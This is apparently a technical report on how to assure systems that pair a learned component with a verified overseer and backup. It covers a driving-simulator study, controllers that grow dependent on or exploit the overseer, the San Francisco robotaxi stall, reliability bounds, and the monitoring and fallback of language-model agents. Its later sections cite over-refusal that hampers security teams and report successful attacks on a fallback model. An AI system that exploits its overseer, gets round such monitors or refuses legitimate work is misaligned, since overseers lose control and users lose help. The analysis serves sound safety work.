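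Terrosi and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car from camera images, and they saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The overseer used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. Each version of the network first drove the same 2,400 scenarios, at four levels of traffic, without the overseer. The researchers then replayed every drive with the overseer, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash.

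Training reduced the network's own crashes considerably, though not steadily. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training, averaged over the four traffic levels.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the overseer | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of those crashes that the overseer prevented | about 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the overseer | 0.154 | 0.174 |

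The fifth version was the better driver, but the car was safer with the second version. If a team had measured the share of crashes that the overseer prevented with the second version, and assumed the same share for the fifth, it would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39% too low.

A fall in the overseer's share doesn't by itself make the car less safe. Over 1,000 km, the overseer prevented about 449 crashes with the second version and 244 with the fifth. If training had only removed crashes that the overseer would have prevented anyway, the car would have been as safe as before. It became less safe because crashes that the overseer couldn't prevent rose from about 154 to 174. At any one traffic level, that rise is small enough to be partly chance, but it occurred at all four.

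*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) names these quantities. The safety gain is how much the overseer improves a particular ML component, and the residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with a perfect one. In the driving experiment, the safety gain nearly halved while the residual hazard rose. Developers should use the residual hazard to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough, because a large safety gain may only mean that the ML component is bad.

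Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers only as proof that the effect can occur. The simulated car was still crashing every few kilometres when they stopped training it. The overseer was also crude. In heavy traffic with the fifth version, it raised a false alarm on about 0.8% of its checks, which at ten checks a second is nearly 290 an hour. They ignored any crashes that needless braking might have caused.

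The result doesn't contradict Wan and colleagues' theorem on replacing the ML component, because the theorem requires a limit on the overseer's errors that holds for every possible ML component. Terrosi and colleagues measured an average for one component at a time, which doesn't carry over to another. An engineer can rely on the theorem after proving that the overseer acts in time from every state the vehicle can reach, but one who has only measured how often it does so has to measure again after each update. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the whole system every time the ML component changes, which they call "much more onerous" than testing the parts separately.

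### Networks that come to rely on the overseer

In the driving experiment, the network learned without the overseer. A network trained with the overseer present may learn to depend on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They then tested each controller with the overseer on and off.

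One task was to dock a small spacecraft with another. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The overseer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. In some training runs, the controller received a small penalty each time the overseer intervened. The table shows success rates for one training method and one type of overseer.

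| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with overseer on | Success with overseer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the overseer. Whether they did varied with the random numbers used in training, even when the task and settings were the same. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. The most reliable method was to train without an overseer and penalise the controller for breaking the safety limits. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft.

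Later work also found that learned controllers can benefit from the overseer. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Disabling the overseer and its penalty shortened the average wait by 21% for a quadrotor and 46% for a pole balanced on a cart. Position errors roughly tripled for the quadrotor and doubled for the cart. The paper's explanation is that the overseer limits what the controller learns, and then provides a minimum level of safety that the controller can exploit.

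A vehicle that always has an overseer may perform better by exploiting it, so this is not necessarily a fault. But it weakens the claim that the system has two layers of protection. Without its overseer, the two-dimensional docking controller succeeds only a third of the time. A dependent controller may also trigger the backup far more often than the backup's designers expected. Test teams can check for dependence with little effort by running the ML component in a simulator with the overseer on and off and comparing the results. They should repeat the check after retraining, because chance plays a large part in whether a controller becomes dependent.

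### The San Francisco power cut

Testing one vehicle can't show what happens when hundreds need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, and at a later hearing city officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind them.

Waymo gives its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Waymo then paused its service and told the cars to pull over.

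ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower than the number of stoppages. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

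Waymo doesn't describe its cars as paired systems, but stopping to ask a person serves the same purpose as a backup. A simple calculation shows how it can work for each car and fail for the fleet. Suppose that 20 staff each answer two requests a minute, so together they answer 40. On a normal day, each of 1,000 cars asks once every two hours. That produces about eight requests a minute, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, each car can drive for only ten minutes before it has to ask again. With 40 answers a minute for 1,000 cars, each car gets an answer once every 25 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving and half a minute getting the answer, so its wait is

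$$\frac{1000}{40} - 10 - 0.5 = 14.5 \text{ minutes}$$

At any moment, about 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still.

With the same staff, a trial of 100 cars in a power cut would produce fewer than ten requests a minute and no queue. Long waits begin only when the fleet exceeds about 420 cars. This fits Waymo's account that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The company says it is giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If each of the 1,000 cars in the example asked for confirmation only once every 30 minutes, the staff could keep up. However, Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so somebody has to test whether the cars are as safe with fewer confirmations.

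The power cut may also have reduced the help available to the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Soon afterwards, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that lost connections might have kept the cars from getting help. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Whatever the cause, a single event can both increase demand for a backup and disable it, so a test should include both conditions at once.

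Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car independently. A developer could test for this before another power cut by simulating the whole fleet on a map of the city with a third of the traffic lights out. The simulation should include the remote staff and their queue of requests.

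An attacker could also stop a fleet by triggering its fail-safe behaviour. Haugh and colleagues list such attacks as a subject for research, giving the example of an unmanned aircraft whose collision avoidance reacts repeatedly to objects that only seem to be close.

### Keeping the number of tests manageable

If each of the four parts of a paired system can be in ten conditions, there are 40 conditions to test one at a time but 10,000 combinations. Software testers often run only enough tests to cover every pair of conditions, because they expect most failures to need only one or two. Here, 100 well-chosen runs can cover every pair, but they could easily miss a failure that needs three particular conditions at once.

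Hazard analysis can help the team choose which combinations to test. In SHARD, a method described by Fenn and colleagues, an analyst asks what would happen if each message between parts were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. The paired system has five interfaces, which gives 25 questions and 300 pairs of faults. The analyst can discard most of the pairs by reasoning backwards from the accident. They would keep a late position reading paired with a stuck brake, for example, because the late reading hides the danger and the stuck brake prevents the aircraft from stopping. The case of the aircraft that braked until its camera lost the line would come under "wrong", but the analyst would find it only by asking how braking affects the camera. Fenn and colleagues expect machine learning to require further questions.

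Engineers can also write a contract for each interface, stating what a part may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that if an updated learned part meets the same contracts, engineers may not need to verify the whole system again. For the taxiing network, the contract might assume daylight and a speed of at most 5 metres per second, and guarantee a position estimate accurate to within half a metre.

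The driving experiment shows how hard it is to choose the right guarantee. A contract that limited only the network's own crashes would have accepted the fifth version, which made the car less safe. The contract would have to limit the dangers that the overseer can't handle, for example by forbidding the network to approach an obstacle too fast for lidar-triggered braking to work. Conventional software can enforce a rule like that while the car is moving. Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda and don't report an experiment, so they don't show how much retesting contracts would save.

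A team can also search the whole system for failures automatically. SYSAI, He and Schumann's program for the taxiing aircraft, concentrates its simulated runs where the results are most uncertain or close to the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

Suppose the team varies the aircraft's starting position and heading, with 100 values of each. Testing every combination would take 10,000 three-minute runs, or 500 hours. The boundary between success and failure might pass through only about 200 of those combinations, so a search that stayed near it could finish in 10 to 20 hours. But the number of combinations near the boundary still multiplies with every condition the team adds. The search therefore relies on similar conditions usually giving similar results, and it may miss a small, isolated group of failures.

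He and Schumann's results show why the whole system should be searched. They tested two networks separately and found a small bias in one and large errors in the other when the aircraft was far to one side. Yet both guided the aircraft satisfactorily, because the steering controller tolerated their errors. A team that tested only the networks might have rejected a system that worked. By searching the whole system, they also found that performance dropped sharply after 14:00, because the aircraft cast its shadow on the runway and the network had been trained only on images taken at 9:00. They therefore added a rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

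They don't report a search with the overseer and the conventional fallback switching in and out. That search would most directly address the guidebook's concern about harmful interactions. Once a team has built the simulator, it could repeat the search after every update, making the joint assessment that Terrosi and colleagues call for much less burdensome. The team would still have to check on a real runway that the simulator reproduces effects such as the shadow.

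### Evidence on cost

None of these researchers compares test hours for the same vehicle with and without a backup, which would settle much of the dispute. Terrosi and colleagues give no hours to support their judgment that joint assessment is more onerous, and He and Schumann don't say how many runs their search saved. Fenn and colleagues question whether the protective parts are cheaper to assure, but they give no cost figures. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testers should warn developers early about how runtime assurance would affect cost and schedule, which leaves each project to make its own estimate.

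A fair comparison would have to count the hours engineers spend on proofs and hazard analysis, because pairing an ML component with a verified backup replaces some tests with that work. It would also have to cover several updates to the ML component, since supporters of pairing expect much of the saving to come from not repeating the safety tests after each update.

In the driving experiment, Terrosi and colleagues needed 12,000 simulated drives to test five versions of the network alone, and another 12,000 to test them with the overseer. Adding the overseer therefore doubled the number of drives for this car, which crashed every few kilometres.

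## Comparing the two test budgets in numbers

Without measured test hours to compare, engineers have to rely on a calculation. Multiplying the ML component's failure rate by the share of its failures that the overseer misses can give a badly wrong answer, but in 2012 Littlewood and Rushby found a similar product that engineers can defend.

### Why hard cases spoil the multiplication

Two systems that each fail in one case out of 1,000 can fail together far more often than once in a million cases, because some cases are hard for both, just as some pedestrians are hard for every sensor to see.

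If the two systems' failure probabilities are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the probability that both fail is

$$p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ measure how difficult a case is for each kind of system. Their covariance is positive when the same cases are difficult for both, and engineers can rarely estimate it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it "simplistic" to multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and claim 10⁻⁸.

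Overseers have the same problem. Engineers often describe an overseer by its coverage, the share of the ML component's failures that it catches. In Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiment, this share changed as the network learned. Popov and Strigini (2010) point out in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that if a team measures coverage in each kind of situation, averages the results and multiplies by the overall failure rate, it also leaves out a covariance. Since the sign of that covariance is unknown, the team can't tell whether its answer is too high or too low.

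### The Sizewell B protection system

Littlewood and Rushby's approach came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where one of them worked on the assessment of the protection system in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so its requirement was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. (A demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down.)

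The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. It is simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults. A regulator probably wouldn't treat this claim as certain, but might accept a high probability that it is true.

Let $p_A$ now be the probability that the primary system fails on a demand. Let $p_B$ be the secondary system's probability of imperfection, which is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever stop it from shutting down the reactor. The argument then has three steps:

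1. The reactor stays on only if both systems fail, which can't happen if the secondary system is perfect.
2. If the secondary system is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every demand that defeats the primary system.
3. Engineers finished the secondary system before the demand arose. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that the secondary system has a flaw says nothing about whether the primary system will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

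$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A\,p_B$$

Hard cases no longer spoil the multiplication, because step 2 already assumes that a flawed secondary system fails in all of them.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes of failure common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs. In their example, this term is 10⁻⁵, the primary system's failure probability is 10⁻³ and the secondary system's probability of imperfection is 10⁻². The product of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 2×10⁻⁵. Guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so improving either system could at most halve the total.

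### The bound for an overseer

An overseer differs from a second protection system because it watches a component that runs all the time. Let $F$ be the rate at which the ML component causes danger, per hour, and let $P$ be the probability that the overseer is imperfect. If the overseer misses a danger, it must be imperfect. The rate of missed dangers is therefore at most the rate at which the ML component causes danger while an imperfect overseer is on duty, which is $F \times P$. Littlewood and Rushby add $M$, the rate of failures in parts that the two share, such as sensors:

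$$\text{rate of undetected failures} \le M + F\times P$$

They had conventional software in mind, but the argument doesn't depend on how the main component works, so it also applies to a neural network, as long as $F$ was measured under the conditions in which the network will operate.

The product is an average over all the overseers a team might have built. If $P$ is 5×10⁻⁴, one overseer in 2,000 has a flaw. Every aircraft in a fleet uses the same design, so either the whole fleet has the flaw or none of it does. The fleet will probably have no undetected failures of this kind, but there is a small chance that each aircraft has as many as one every $1/F$ hours.

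### A separate bound for false interventions

A false intervention requires only a flaw in the overseer, while a missed danger also requires the ML component to fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give false interventions a separate bound, $M_2 + F_2 \times P_2$. $P_2$ is the probability that the overseer has any flaw that could cause a false intervention, $F_2$ is how often it would intervene falsely if it had one, and $M_2$ covers shared parts. The ML component's good record doesn't lower this bound, because the component's failure rate, $F$, isn't in it.

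If false interventions are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that $P_2$ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests show that even a flawed overseer would intervene falsely less than about once in 1,000 hours, $P_2$ could be about 10⁻³, because the product of the two is still about 10⁻⁶.

To combine the two kinds of failure, they multiply each failure's rate by the severity of its worst consequence and add the results. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway once in 10 million hours and stops needlessly once in 100 hours. The needless stops do more total harm unless leaving the runway is over 100,000 times as bad as one stop. The count of needless stops should also include those caused by noisy sensors or an overly strict limit, which can happen even if the overseer's software is perfect.

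### Two budgets for the same target

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from a real vehicle. The target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A stand-alone system needs 30 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure to show this at 95% confidence, according to the failure-free test formula.

Littlewood and Rushby's formula has no term for the backup, so the example adds one for the paired system. The overseer activates the backup once every 100 hours, and the backup fails dangerously in one activation out of a million.

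| What the team has to show | Limit | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone system:** all dangerous failures | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours |
| **Paired system:** dangers caused by the ML component ($F$) | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 hours |
| Probability that the overseer is imperfect ($P$) | 5×10⁻⁴ | Mostly proof and analysis |
| Backup failures (10⁻² activations per hour × 10⁻⁶) | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 million activations |
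| Shared failures ($M$) | 4×10⁻⁸ per hour | 75 million hours |

The product $F \times P$ is 5×10⁻⁸ and the backup adds 10⁻⁸, which leaves 4×10⁻⁸ for shared failures. Testing the backup takes 100,000 hours at two minutes per activation. The ML component takes another 30,000 hours, so the total is 130,000 hours, about 1/230 of the stand-alone test.

But showing by testing alone that shared failures are rare enough would take 75 million hours, two and a half times as long as the stand-alone test. Shared failures are allowed only part of the target, so testing for them takes longer than testing for the whole target, whatever figures are used. If the team has no other evidence about shared failures, it would do better to run the complete paired system for 30 million hours.

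The comparison also slightly favors the paired system. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for combining confidence levels, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the team is 95% confident of each of the four limits, its doubts add up to 20%, so it can be only 80% confident of the total. To reach 95% overall, it needs 98.75% confidence in each limit, which lengthens the tests by nearly half. The ML component and backup then need about 190,000 hours, still only about 1/160 of the hours needed for the stand-alone test.

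### When pairing wins

The next table changes one assumption at a time and adjusts the other limits to keep the total at 10⁻⁷. It assumes that the team can establish $P$ and $M$ by analysis, and it counts only the tests of the ML component and the backup, at 95% confidence for each.

| Change | What the team now has to show | Test hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 130,000 |
| $P$ is 1% | $F$ below 5×10⁻⁶ | 700,000 |
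| $P$ is 10% | $F$ below 5×10⁻⁷ | 6.1 million |
| $P$ is 50% | $F$ below 10⁻⁷ | 30.1 million |
| The team can show only that $F$ is below 10⁻³ | $P$ below 5×10⁻⁵ | 103,000 |
| The backup activates once an hour | Backup failure below 10⁻⁸ per activation | 10 million |
| The backup activates 3.6 times an hour | Backup failure below 2.8×10⁻⁹ per activation | 36 million |
| $M$ is 8×10⁻⁸ | $F$ below 2×10⁻⁵ | 250,000 |
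| $M$ is 9×10⁻⁸ or more | Impossible with this backup | – |

Pairing saves test hours even if the overseer is fairly likely to have a flaw. If $T$ is the target and $B$ is the rate of backup failures, the test of the ML component is shorter than the stand-alone test by a factor of

$$\frac{T-M-B}{T\times P}$$

In the original example this is 0.5 divided by 5×10⁻⁴, or 1,000. The saving disappears when $P$ reaches 50%.

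Frequent false interventions can also cancel the saving. In the earlier example, an overseer that is wrong in one check out of 10,000 intervenes falsely 3.6 times an hour. At that rate, the backup has to be so reliable that testing it takes longer than testing the stand-alone system.

This assumes that a backup failure is dangerous even when the activation was unnecessary. That would be true of a car that swerves, but perhaps not of an aircraft whose brakes fail to respond to a false alarm. If only the 10⁻⁴ real dangers per hour count, the backup can fail in one activation in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 activations, or 1,000 hours.

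The target matters because proof and analysis take effort that isn't counted in testing hours. Suppose they take as much effort as 100,000 hours of testing. At a target of 10⁻⁷, the paired system still takes less than a hundredth of the effort of the stand-alone one. At 10⁻⁴, the stand-alone test takes only 30,000 hours, so pairing takes more effort. The two take equal effort at about 3×10⁻⁵, or one failure in 33,000 hours, although a team might also need less analysis for a modest target.

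Updating the network increases the advantage of pairing. Testing ten versions of a stand-alone network takes 300 million hours. In the paired system, testing the network ten times and the backup once takes 400,000 hours, if nothing else changes and the network doesn't activate the backup more often. Under Wan and colleagues' theorem, the team could argue that the system is safe without testing the network. But the theorem doesn't take the network's good record into account, so the team would need stronger evidence about the overseer.

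### Evidence about shared failures

The whole saving depends on showing that $M$ is small without testing the complete system for 75 million hours. Littlewood and Rushby think that suitable design and assurance can do this for an overseer. For example, a developer can give the overseer its own sensors, and then only has to analyse what is still shared, such as the power supply.

Some of the evidence may already exist. If 10,000 other vehicles use the same power supply for 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 75 million hours in two and a half years. This helps only if those vehicles use the part in similar conditions and their operators report every failure. Service records for individual parts also don't reveal mistakes in the new vehicle's requirements. A requirements mistake caused the fuel emergency on the Airbus A340.

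### Where a value for P could come from

$P$ is a judgment about one overseer, based on how engineers built it, what they proved about it and how it performed in tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed system. They used the cautious end of that range in their example because nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. The 5×10⁻⁴ in the example above is therefore rather optimistic.

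A mathematical proof doesn't make $P$ zero, because the specification may be wrong. No one can measure $P$ directly either. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one overseer in 2,000 is imperfect, a team would have to build about 6,000 overseers by the same process and find no flaw in any.

The closest thing to such a measurement is an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately. Only six had no failures in extensive testing, according to *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017). That would put $P$ at 78% or more, but Zhao and colleagues don't consider this figure realistic for real applications.

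Ordinary testing adds surprisingly little. A program may pass a million tests because it is perfect, or because it has a flaw that causes one failure in a billion demands. The tests can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose asking whether a system is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure probability is below some tiny limit $\varepsilon$. If $P_q$ is the probability that the second system is not quasi-perfect, the bound for two protection systems becomes

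$$\varepsilon\,(1-P_q) + p_A\,P_q$$

A quasi-perfect system fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and any other system might fail whenever the first one does. The table gives results from one of their illustrative calculations, with $\varepsilon$ set at one in a million. The assessor initially believes that at least 90% of systems built this way are perfect.

| Demands without failure | Highest probability that the system is not perfect | Highest probability that it is not quasi-perfect |
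|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

If the standard is perfection, the assessor's doubt never falls below 2.8%, however long the tests last. Even with that much doubt, the ML component in the two-budget example would need only about 1.7 million test hours, 18 times fewer than the stand-alone system. If the standard is quasi-perfection, about four million demands would reduce the doubt to 5×10⁻⁴. At two minutes each, they would take 135,000 hours, roughly as long as the tests of the ML component and backup combined, though a team could replay recorded sensor data much faster.

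A quasi-perfect overseer may fail more often after developers retrain the network, because its low failure rate is for a particular mix of dangers and the new network may cause a different mix. A perfect overseer doesn't have this disadvantage, because it stays perfect with any network.

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper asked whether assessors would be any more willing to supply a few such probabilities than to describe their beliefs completely, since a mistake would have the same legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues replied that their method makes the task much easier, and that an assessor who can't supply even those probabilities should refuse. That assessor would then have only the 30-million-hour test.

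### Whether doubts about F and P go together

The derivation treats $F$ and $P$ as known. In practice an assessor is unsure of both, and a single discovery may raise both estimates. If the ML component fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the requirements, the overseer's designers may have misunderstood them too.

Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the project was good or bad. In a good project, $F$ is 2×10⁻⁵ and $P$ is 10⁻⁴. In a bad one, $F$ is 1.8×10⁻⁴ and $P$ is 9×10⁻⁴. The averages of $F$ and $P$ are the same as in the two-budget example, and their product is 5×10⁻⁸. But $F$ times $P$ is 2×10⁻⁹ in a good project and 1.6×10⁻⁷ in a bad one, which averages 8.2×10⁻⁸, so the allowance for shared failures falls from 4×10⁻⁸ to 8×10⁻⁹.

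Littlewood and Rushby think that beliefs about the main component and the overseer can plausibly be independent, because the main component follows detailed operational requirements while the overseer checks a simple property taken from the safety argument. This is reasonable for a taxiing network and a GPS monitor, but less convincing if both teams relied on the same description of the operating conditions, because a hazard missing from that description could cause both components to fail. The assessor should then include doubt about the description in $M$.

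Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an assessor's remaining doubt can raise the average failure probability if the assessor makes no assumption about independence. In their example, the assessor is 95% sure that the first protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% sure that the second system's probability of not being quasi-perfect is below 1%. The average failure probability could still be as high as about 5%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that both systems are useless. If the assessor is also certain that the two figures are no worse than 10⁻³ and 10%, this maximum falls to about 5×10⁻⁶. Justifying such outer limits therefore helps far more than only refining the 95% figures.

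### Dangers that a perfect overseer misses

Even an overseer with perfect software can miss dangers if its sensors are inaccurate or if the property it checks is a poor match for the danger (low fidelity). If it misses a share $m$ of the ML component's dangers for these reasons, the total increases by $F \times m$. With $F$ at 10⁻⁴, missing one danger in 1,000 would use up the entire target of 10⁻⁷.

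The overseer must miss fewer than one danger in 10,000 to keep this term below 10⁻⁸. Showing this takes 30,000 staged dangers without a miss. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of testing, which seems practical provided the staged dangers resemble the real ones. Popov and Strigini accept artificial faults when testers can reproduce the real mix, for example by exposing a computer to the same kind of radiation it will meet in service, but stronger. For design faults, they warn that the chance of missing an artificial fault may be "totally unrelated" to the chance of missing a real one.

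If the team instead waited for the network to cause 30,000 dangers by itself, at one every 10,000 hours, it would need 300 million hours. So pairing saves the most test time when the overseer checks something physical, such as distance from the runway's edge, because the team can then stage dangers without imitating the network's mistakes.

### After one mistake by the overseer

All these budgets assume tests without failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the effect of one mistake by a self-driving car's overseer. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the overseer is wrong in fewer than about one decision in nine billion. The overseer makes a mistake after a long run without any has made the assessor 95% confident that its error rate is within a chosen limit.

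If the record shows only that a mistake occurred, enough further correct decisions will restore the assessor's 95% confidence. If it shows that the mistake was a false intervention, that confidence may fall to zero and never recover. A sceptic could have believed from the start that a good overseer would make only the other kind of mistake, so a single false intervention proves that this one isn't good. The assessor can avoid this only by justifying in advance a minimum rate, however small, for each kind of mistake. Salako and Muhammad conclude that records that omit the kind of mistake can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

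Keeping detailed records takes work because nobody sees what the car would have done without the intervention. Analysts have to simulate it before they can classify the intervention as necessary or false.

Littlewood and Rushby's rule for a part claimed to be perfect is stricter. If the final tests reveal a single failure, the claim fails and the developer has to replace the part completely. The developer of a paired system should therefore budget for the overseer on the assumption that it may have to be built and verified twice.

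## General-purpose AI, where safe fallbacks are harder to define

A taxiing aircraft can stop as a backup, because a stationary aircraft is usually safe. A language model, which generates text in reply to text, has no equivalent, because people use it for medical questions, computer code and letters of complaint, and no single response is safe in every case. Software agents are language models that also run programs, send messages and change files, so stopping one partway through a task can cause damage.

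Wan and colleagues say the ML components their theorem covers include language models that plan actions. But the theorem requires a function that determines whether each possible state is a violation, and a backup with a safety certificate based on that function. Engineers can write such a function for a robot arm that must keep its distance from people, but nobody has written one for answers to biology questions.

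### Which premises survive

Suppose an agent moves 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, copying each record and then deleting the original. The rule that the ML component must not bypass the overseer also works well here. The company doesn't give the agent a database password and sends all its commands through a small conventional program. Engineers can verify that program, and testers can try every other route to the database.

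The recoverable region is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, where it consists of the states from which the backup can still undo the damage. A deleted record can be restored if another copy exists, but an email cannot be taken back once a customer has read it. The overseer therefore has to act before each irreversible step. For a language model that only answers questions, that step is showing the answer to the user.

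Whether the protective parts are easier to verify than the ML component depends on the danger. A conventional program can enforce the rule "never delete a record until its copy matches". But if recognising the danger requires another language model, the test team has to test that learned overseer too.

### Refusing or stopping

Refusing a request is the simplest backup. Engineers can easily verify that a program only sends a fixed message, but it is harder to verify that refusing is harmless. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models hamper security teams during an attack, while the attackers face no such restrictions. If a model refuses to analyse a malicious program, the attack continues. Testers therefore have to measure how often the system refuses urgent, legitimate requests.

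Stopping can do more harm than refusing, because the task has already begun. If the database agent stops after 6,000 records, neither database is complete. A conventional program can prevent this by keeping every original until the new database holds a matching copy of all 10,000, then switching over. If the agent stops before the switch, the company keeps using the old database.

Engineers can prove that this works in whatever order the agent copies the records. Testing alone would provide much weaker evidence. Stopping the original agent after each of its 20,000 copying and deleting steps would take about 56 hours at ten seconds a test and would cover only one order of steps.

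The proof covers only the database. The company could hold back emails to customers until the move is complete. But an agent that negotiates prices by email can't hold its messages back, because each one depends on the last reply. If it stops partway through, a supplier may still accept its latest offer, so testers need to check that somebody takes over the open offers.

### Asking a person or running a conventional program

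When a person is the backup, engineers can verify that no command runs without approval, but testers still have to find out whether the person notices bad commands. Suppose an agent requests approval for 200 commands a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and lets through one harmful command every five days on average.

To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of harmful requests, a team needs to test the reviewer on about 60 of them and find no misses. The agent would take 300 days to produce that many, so the team should plant them among the ordinary requests. The reviewer should see the actual command, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. The reviewer also needs the right expertise. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a lay person could check an AI system's explanation of its medical advice. An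 expert who answers too late is also a poor backup.

Where a conventional program can do the job, it offers the strongest guarantee. For example, a delivery company could fall back on its standard routes whenever an agent's plan fails a check. Engineers could prove that those routes respect the drivers' legal hours, and testers would check that the routes still work when a road closes. However, people often use a language model because no conventional program can do the task. In those cases, such as writing a thoughtful letter of apology, the backup amounts to a refusal.

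### Handing over to a more restricted model

The AI company Anthropic has sold a product with this kind of backup since June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for approved organisations. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users send to Fable. If they flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Engineers can verify the program that redirects the request, but the backup is a large language model that nobody can fully verify.

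According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests about offensive cybersecurity currently go to the model Opus 4.8, and those about risky biology or the development of advanced language models go to Opus 5. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system refuses without switching to another model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

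This arrangement limits harm mainly by limiting capability. In its system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety and abilities, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests it reports. So an attacker whom the system switches to Opus 5 should get less help.

Opus can still cause harm. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports from the same system card that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. Testers should therefore evaluate the fallback on flagged requests, since those are the ones it will receive. Its results on ordinary requests could be misleadingly good.

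A fallback is usually more useful than a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports tests of Fable 5 by the company Vals AI. On graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones and 56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. But the safeguards still lower performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on the Terminal-Bench test, a gap that paddo attributes to cybersecurity safeguards acting on unrelated tasks. Since the underlying model is the same, the gap is a fairly direct measure of the safeguards' effect.

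How often the system falls back depends heavily on the task. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which they affected about 8% of tasks in one general collection and 35% in Agents' Last Exam, which tests software agents on long tasks. A company planning to use such a system should measure the rate on its own tasks.

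### Changing models in the middle of a task

In Agents' Last Exam, the success rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The difference could come from the weaker model, the handover or harder tasks. Testers could separate these causes by running Opus 4.8 from the start on the same tasks.

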